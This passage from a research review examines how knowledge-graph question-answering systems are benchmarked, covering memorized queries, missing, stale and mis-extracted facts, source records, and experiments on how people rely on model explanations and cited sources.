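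A program that ignores the question and moves at random on the trimmed graph correctly answers more than half of the questions in PathQuestion-Large. One likely reason is that the starting entity is already a reference answer in 33.0% of the set's records, and the program can stay there. One of these questions is "what is the recording of recording of Robin_Hood's recording?" In the annotations, 83% of the three-step paths go back to the entity they have just left.

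The larger graph also adds answers that the reference lacks. "Who is the child of shah_shuja's parent?" originally had one answer, Shah Shuja himself. The source graph adds three of his brothers, and the benchmark counts them as wrong. Qwen3's score on the PathQuestion source graph rises from 31.4% to 47.8% when every answer reached through the annotated relations is counted as correct, so missing reference answers explain part of the drop.

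MINERVA's result on PathQuestion-Large matters most for explanation. Its accuracy fell by only 11 points on the source graph, but the overlap between its paths and the annotated ones fell from 0.73 to 0.33 out of 1. It still usually reached a reference answer, but mostly by paths other than the annotated ones.

### Queries that a model remembers

Even when a database computes the answer, a model may have written the query partly from memory. Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, tested this with 11 open models and three kinds of prompt. The first contained only the question, such as "Who developed Skype?" The second added the Wikidata identifiers the query needs, with their meanings. The third replaced those identifiers with random numbers and did not mention Wikidata.

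On QALD-9-plus, a widely used set, Mistral-Large wrote a correct query for 6% of questions without help, 61% with the real identifiers and 46% with the masked ones. Masking lowered Qwen 2.5 72B's score less, from 56% to 50%. On the rarely used MCWQ set, the best result was 15% with real identifiers and 1% with masked ones.

Gashkov and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to memorization. They reworded 140 of the MCWQ questions to test whether clumsy wording caused the gap, and scores barely improved. The MCWQ questions may still be harder, though, because many combine more conditions. The error analysis is more convincing evidence of memorization. Several models wrote real Wikidata identifiers into queries for the masked graph, although the prompt didn't contain them, so the models must have learned them in training. A company with a private graph should therefore expect lower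 accuracy than models achieve on public sets.

### Missing, outdated and wrongly extracted facts

If Spielberg's nationality is missing from the toy graph, the query returns no one. Such gaps are common. Jwa and colleagues found that the graphs many researchers use for these benchmarks do not lead to any reference answer for 4.4% of WebQSP questions and 19.3% of CWQ questions. In the experiments in *Explore-over-Graph* (2026), every graph-based method lost accuracy on both sets when the graph was made less complete.

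Some systems fill such a gap by having the language model supply the missing triple from memory. The path then looks complete, but one of its steps comes from the model's weights, not the graph. Requiring a supporting text for each added triple seems a natural safeguard. In *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026) tested it on graphs from which known triples had been deleted, so they could tell which additions were correct. An exhaustive search of the text collection found no supporting passage for between 76% and 96% of the correct additions. Most such facts never appear in a single passage that names both entities, so the lack of a source is weak evidence that a triple is false.

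Between 95% and 97% of the correct answers did not depend on any unsupported addition, so a reader could see a step in the path that the system did not need to reach the answer.

Outdated facts are harder to notice because the triples were once true. Freebase, the graph behind WebQSP and CWQ, has had no maintenance since 2016. Newer sources can go stale within months. In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, stale or incorrect graph data caused 30 (35%) of the errors annotators found in the generated questions. Most came from company filings, where the figures change every quarter.

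Graphs that language models extract from text have gaps and mistakes. In *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?* (2026), five extraction setups recovered between 1,485 and 3,860 of 17,284 reference facts, or 9% to 22%. The reference was also unreliable. Two other language models judged that the documents supported 16% to 21% of the facts that the benchmark counted as wrong. Where the extractor and the reference linked a name to different entities, the same two models judged the reference link incorrect in almost two-thirds of the sampled cases. An extractor could produce the error in the toy graph by confusing the director Tom Hooper with an American of the same name.

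### Whether software can find the false facts

The contradiction check built by Jwa and colleagues can test very few facts, because it needs a second path and only 451 of 17,881 mentions of facts between named entities (2.5%) had one. Adding a rule that flags a second value for a relation that normally has only one, such as place of birth, would raise the share it could test to 4.8%. Even with this rule, the check would miss Hooper's false nationality in the toy graph, because no other path connects him to "American" and the false value has replaced the true one.

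Where a second path existed, the check flagged 27.6% of the mentions that nobody had confirmed as errors. The team also tried it on errors that were already in Freebase, surrounding each suspect fact with others to give the check more information. Its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. That result is based on 25 errors, and language models supplied the labels, though labels from a different model gave nearly the same value. There is no evidence yet that such a check works on natural errors, but the data are too limited to rule it out.

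The team estimated that 1.7% of the facts they could compare with Wikidata were wrong, or 4.2% by another model's stricter labels. If errors were independent, about 5% of three-triple paths would contain at least one error at the lower rate, and about 12% at the higher rate. When the team replaced a needed fact in the graph with a wrong one, 43.1% of the affected WebQSP questions got a wrong answer that neither of the team's checks detected.

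### A source for every triple

Software rarely catches false triples, so readers need a way to check them. A source record attached to a triple can supply the document, the passage, the date and the name of the program that extracted the triple. If the record for (Tom Hooper, nationality, American) leads to a page that describes Hooper as a British director, the reader can see the mistake. The date would also help a reader notice that a triple may name a former head of government.

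TGComplete, built by Kang and colleagues, keeps such records. It adds a missing triple only if it finds supporting text, and it stores the identifiers of the passages. Only 15% to 21% of its additions matched the deleted triples, though this was more than the 3% to 14% for a system that relies on memory. Between 24% and 50% of the triples it rejected for lack of supporting text were correct, but the accuracy of its final answers did not measurably fall.

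A source record helps only if the explanation includes all the facts that decided the answer. *OntoKG-EQ* (Nasir, Saeed and colleagues, 2026) applies the same test to three sets of evidence: everything in the graph, the facts the system lists as support for a finding, and the facts it actually delivers to the user. Each test uses only the facts in its own set, and the result is positive, false or unknown. For the Oscar question, the full toy graph gives a positive result for Spielberg. If the user receives only the path from the prize to Spielberg, without his nationality, the result for the delivered facts is unknown.

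The team found this kind of omission when it audited its own financial system. One rule flagged a company announcement if the share price moved sharply or trading volume was unusually high. In 2 of 21 findings, volume had triggered the rule, but the explanation omitted the volume figure. After a fix, all 21 explanations contained enough evidence. The team also applied the audit to hospital waiting times in England for August 2026, where 91 providers met a 92% threshold and 441 did not. Another provider had no data, and the audit marked it as unavailable instead of treating the gap as zero.

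Nasir and colleagues state that a finding can pass the audit and still be false. A wrong number can have the right format, and a well-formed record can point to an irrelevant source. In their source checks, they found scaling errors in the financial data. If an encyclopedia wrongly lists Hooper as American, the path, the triple and the source record will all agree, and exposing the error will require a second, independent source.

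## Studies of people who read explanations and sources

A source record can help catch the false triple about Tom Hooper only if someone opens the record and notices the mistake. Experiments show how readers use explanations and sources in text, and a few small studies show how they use them in graphs.

### Accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowdworkers each judge whether 20 claims were true. The claims' writers had tried to make them hard to check. One group of 16 saw only the claims. A second group also saw ten Wikipedia passages, a third an explanation by ChatGPT (the GPT-3.5 version of 2023), a fourth both, and a fifth two ChatGPT explanations arguing opposite sides.

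Explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, and passages raised it to 73%. Readers needed about 1 minute per claim with an explanation and 2.5 minutes with the passages. But ChatGPT's verdicts were right for 78% of the claims, so people who read its explanations did slightly worse than they would have by accepting every verdict.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 US adults eight factual yes-or-no questions each, with answers from a fictional model called Theta. Participants were not told that half of the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether an answer came with an explanation and whether it came with three clickable sources. They chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, which helps explain the very low scores in the last column below.

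| Experiment | What people saw | Accuracy when the model was right (%) | Accuracy when the model was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | 61 | 49 |
| | Passages | 79 | 54 |
| | Explanation | 87 | 35 |
| | Passages and explanation | 87 | 43 |
| | Explanations for both sides | 73 | 56 |
| Kim and colleagues | Answer only | 67.2 | 21.8 |
| | Answer and explanation | 78.2 | 17.2 |
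| | Answer and sources | 73.4 | 31.8 |
| | Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 23.1 |

In both experiments, explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Sources without an explanation made people more accurate in both cases.

The better choice therefore depends on how often the model is right. When Theta was right half the time, average accuracy was 47.7% with explanations alone and 52.6% with sources alone. If Theta were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, accuracy would be higher with explanations (72.1%) than with sources (69.2%), but people who accepted every answer would score 90%.

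Readers caught some errors that were visible in the explanation itself. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones, but the contradictions occurred in only a few questions, which may have differed in other ways. Si and colleagues similarly found that when readers correctly rejected a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. The steps in the false path for Hooper are consistent with each other, so readers would not have this clue.

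### Sources that few people open

Of the 308 participants in the Theta experiment, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, most people who opened at least one source still answered incorrectly, but they were right more often (37.0%) than people who had sources and opened none (24.2%). People who click may be more careful anyway, so the sources may not account for the whole difference.

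Making the evidence more prominent does not necessarily change what people do. *PaperTrail* (2026) is an interface that sets out the claims and evidence in answers about scholarly papers. In a study with 26 people, it lowered their trust in the language model but did not significantly change how much they relied on the answers or how confident they were. *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of retrieval-augmented answers, found that citing sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation, but only for factual or technical questions. Some participants ignored explanations because they felt they already knew the topic.

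Some readers know too little about a question to have good reason to disagree with the model. In the multiple-choice experiments of *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants chose the answer that the model's explanation supported 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

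### The argument that explanations should make answers checkable

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision only as far as it lets the reader verify the model's answer. In the paper's main example, a model states that a maze has a route to the exit and highlights it. Finding a route may require a long search, but the reader can check the highlighted one just by following it. If it runs through a wall, the reader can discard it and solve the maze without help.

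Suppose a model is right with probability $m$ and the person with probability $h$, and the person can always tell whether the model is right. The person accepts the right answers and works out the rest alone, so their combined accuracy is

$$m + (1 - m)\,h.$$

Even a poor model can help if its answers are easy to check. Fok and Weld give the example of a model that is right 10% of the time and a person who is right 80% of the time. Together they reach an accuracy of $0.10 + 0.90 \times 0.80 = 0.82$.

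Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 results from earlier studies. In 24 of these, the explanation did not allow verification, usually because it only showed which features had influenced the model. People with the model's help outperformed both the model alone and people alone in only three of these 24 results, and in those three they also did so without the explanations. They outperformed both in all five results where the explanation allowed verification. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and the five tasks may have been easier to check for other reasons. An experiment that varied only how easy the explanation was to check would be more convincing.

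*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) argues that earlier studies found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task.

The fact-checking experiment fits this account fairly well. If readers had checked perfectly, they would have accepted ChatGPT's correct verdicts and judged the other claims as well as people without help, reaching an accuracy of $0.78 + 0.22 \times 0.49$, or about 89%. Readers who had only the explanation reached 74%, as we might expect if they couldn't check it. But readers who also had the passages to check against reached only about 77%. The passages lacked some of the necessary evidence for 18.5% of the claims, and reading everything took 2.7 minutes per claim.

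### Why a graph path should be easy to check, and what could go wrong

By this argument, a graph path is a promising kind of explanation. A reader can confirm that Spielberg answers the Oscar question by looking up three triples, while finding him without help might require searching through 97 winners and everyone who directed them. The argument also doesn't require the path to be faithful to the model. Fok and Weld consider faithfulness much less important than verification when a person is making a single decision.

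However, unlike a maze, whose walls the reader can see, a graph can contain false triples, and a reader who doubts the graph has to check each triple elsewhere. Fok and Weld limit their own question-answering example to trusted sources.

Paths help readers check some answers more than others. A broken path doesn't prove an answer wrong, because another, valid path may lead to the same answer. A valid path for Spielberg also doesn't show that he is the only director who qualifies. To check which American director has worked with the most Best Actor winners, the reader would also need the totals for every other candidate.

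The advantage can disappear when the explanation is long. Graph-constrained Reasoning passes ten paths of up to two steps each, or up to 20 triples in total, to the model that gives the final answer. If checking a triple takes 20 seconds (an invented figure), checking them all could take almost seven minutes, which is longer than it took to read the ten Wikipedia passages. Readers also can't check a link if they don't understand its relation name. They may trust a path simply because the system displays it.

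### The few studies that show people graphs

The closest evidence on question answering comes from a study of LinkQ, which uses a language model to turn questions into database queries. *The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems* (2025) reports on 14 practitioners from two organizations who thought aloud while using LinkQ for 60 to 90 minutes. They queried Wikidata and a cybersecurity graph. All had some experience with knowledge graphs and language models, and three had been involved in LinkQ's early development.

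Seven participants checked answers by opening the linked entries in the knowledge graph. Five looked up related facts, such as the full cast of a film, and four accepted answers without checking. One participant without query experience complained that "the relationship nodes are not always immediately interpretable." LinkQ can also draw its results as a graph, but everyone preferred the table, and nobody used the graph as their main view.

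The researchers had warned participants that LinkQ would make mistakes, yet many still trusted wrong answers and cited the displays as a reason. When LinkQ named *Gladiator* as the Best Picture winner of 2023, one participant remembered that the film was old but suggested the recent sequel might have won. The researchers mainly blame this trust on a diagram of the model's progress, which was the participants' favorite feature. People with graph experience inspected the queries, but if a query looked reasonable, they tended to believe the answer even when it was wrong. Because everyone used the same displays, the study can't show how much the displays increased trust.

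Of the 20 practitioners interviewed for *A Preliminary Roadmap for LLMs as Assistants* (2024), 11 wanted a language model to justify its output with a picture of the knowledge graph. One asked for a model that would show users which information came from the graph and which came from the model itself.

*A foundation model for clinician-centered drug repurposing* describes a pilot study of TxGNN, which predicts new uses for existing drugs. TxGNN is a neural network that works on a medical graph, not a language model. Twelve clinicians, researchers and pharmacists each judged 16 predictions. When the predictions came with graph paths, the experts' accuracy was 46% higher and their confidence 49% higher, and they took longer. This is the most encouraging result for graph paths, but 12 of the 16 predictions were correct, so paths that only made people more willing to agree would also have raised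 accuracy. Separate figures for the four wrong predictions would help to show whether this happened.

*Graph AI in Medicine* (2023) mentions another drug study, in which medical professionals responded positively to path explanations. *Design Requirements for Human-Centered Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2024) found only two papers on techniques to help people understand explanations of graph neural networks, one on drugs and one on recommendations.

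*Path-based summary explanations for graph recommenders (extended version)* (2024) showed each of 30 students five pairs of explanations for recommendations. In each pair, one explanation showed the original paths and the other merged them into a small summary graph. The paper reports that 78.67% of participants preferred the summaries, but that percentage isn't possible with 30 people. It matches 118 of the 150 choices. The result suggests that people dislike reading many separate paths, but it doesn't show that summaries help them choose better.

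*Explainable Conversational Question Answering over Heterogeneous Sources via Iterative Graph Neural Networks* (2023) used a more relevant task. Participants saw an answer with its supporting evidence and judged whether the answer was correct and how certain they were. The paper concludes that the evidence was useful, but the system draws on several kinds of source, so the study doesn't test graph paths in particular.

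A graph layout can also help without a knowledge graph. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), 125 students checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Students who saw the steps as an interactive diagram judged 85.6% of the solutions correctly, compared with 73.5% for plain text. Nine of every ten solutions contained an error, so a student who rejected all of them would have scored 90%. How often students located the faulty step is better evidence, and they did so 85.2% of the time with the diagram, compared with 66.1% with plain text. But the diagram was not significantly better than two other interactive formats at helping students judge solutions, so the improvement may come from the controls and highlighting rather than the graph layout. The diagram's nodes also represent steps and quantities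 in a calculation, not facts with sources.

None of these studies measured how graph explanations affect decisions in an organization's daily work. The LinkQ participants were professionals, but they did tasks set by researchers.

### What readers learn about the model

In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether explanations teach people how a model behaves, rather than whether they help people verify its answers. In the study, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted the model's answer to a related question. For example, the first question might ask whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. The volunteers guessed without the model's explanation in one phase and with it in another.

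Participants' average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. For one of the seven kinds of follow-up question, accuracy fell slightly. In the same paper, explanations raised the accuracy of language models acting as predictors by about 15 or 30 percentage points on average, depending on the predictor. Tests with such predictors may therefore greatly overstate what people learn. The human sample is small, but the result suggests that explanations can sound informative and make people more confident while hardly improving their accuracy.

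Readers may also mistake a justification for an account of how the model reached its answer. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT. Nine thought its responses at least partly showed how it had arrived at its answers, two of them because of the sources. Three others, who all knew language models well, firmly rejected this idea. A graph path could easily give the same false impression, since it looks like a record of steps.

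*From Plausible to Actionable*, a position paper from July 2026, proposes judging models' explanations of their own answers by whether people can act on them. For example, a doctor might receive evidence for and against several diagnoses and then decide. The two-sided explanations in the fact-checking experiment were an early test of a similar idea. They raised readers' accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right.

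The position paper requires explanations to be faithful, because people can't safely act on unfaithful ones. This seems to conflict with Fok and Weld, but the right standard depends on what the person wants to do with the explanation. A well-sourced path through the graph may be enough to accept or reject a single answer, but a developer who wants to correct the system needs to know whether the answer came from the graph or from the model's weights.

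The paper reports no experiment of its own. It recommends measuring whether explanations improve people's accuracy, speed, workload and ability to judge when to trust an answer, compared with no explanation or a simpler one. A test of graph paths should include wrong answers with valid paths, like the one for Hooper, because a path could do the most harm in those cases.
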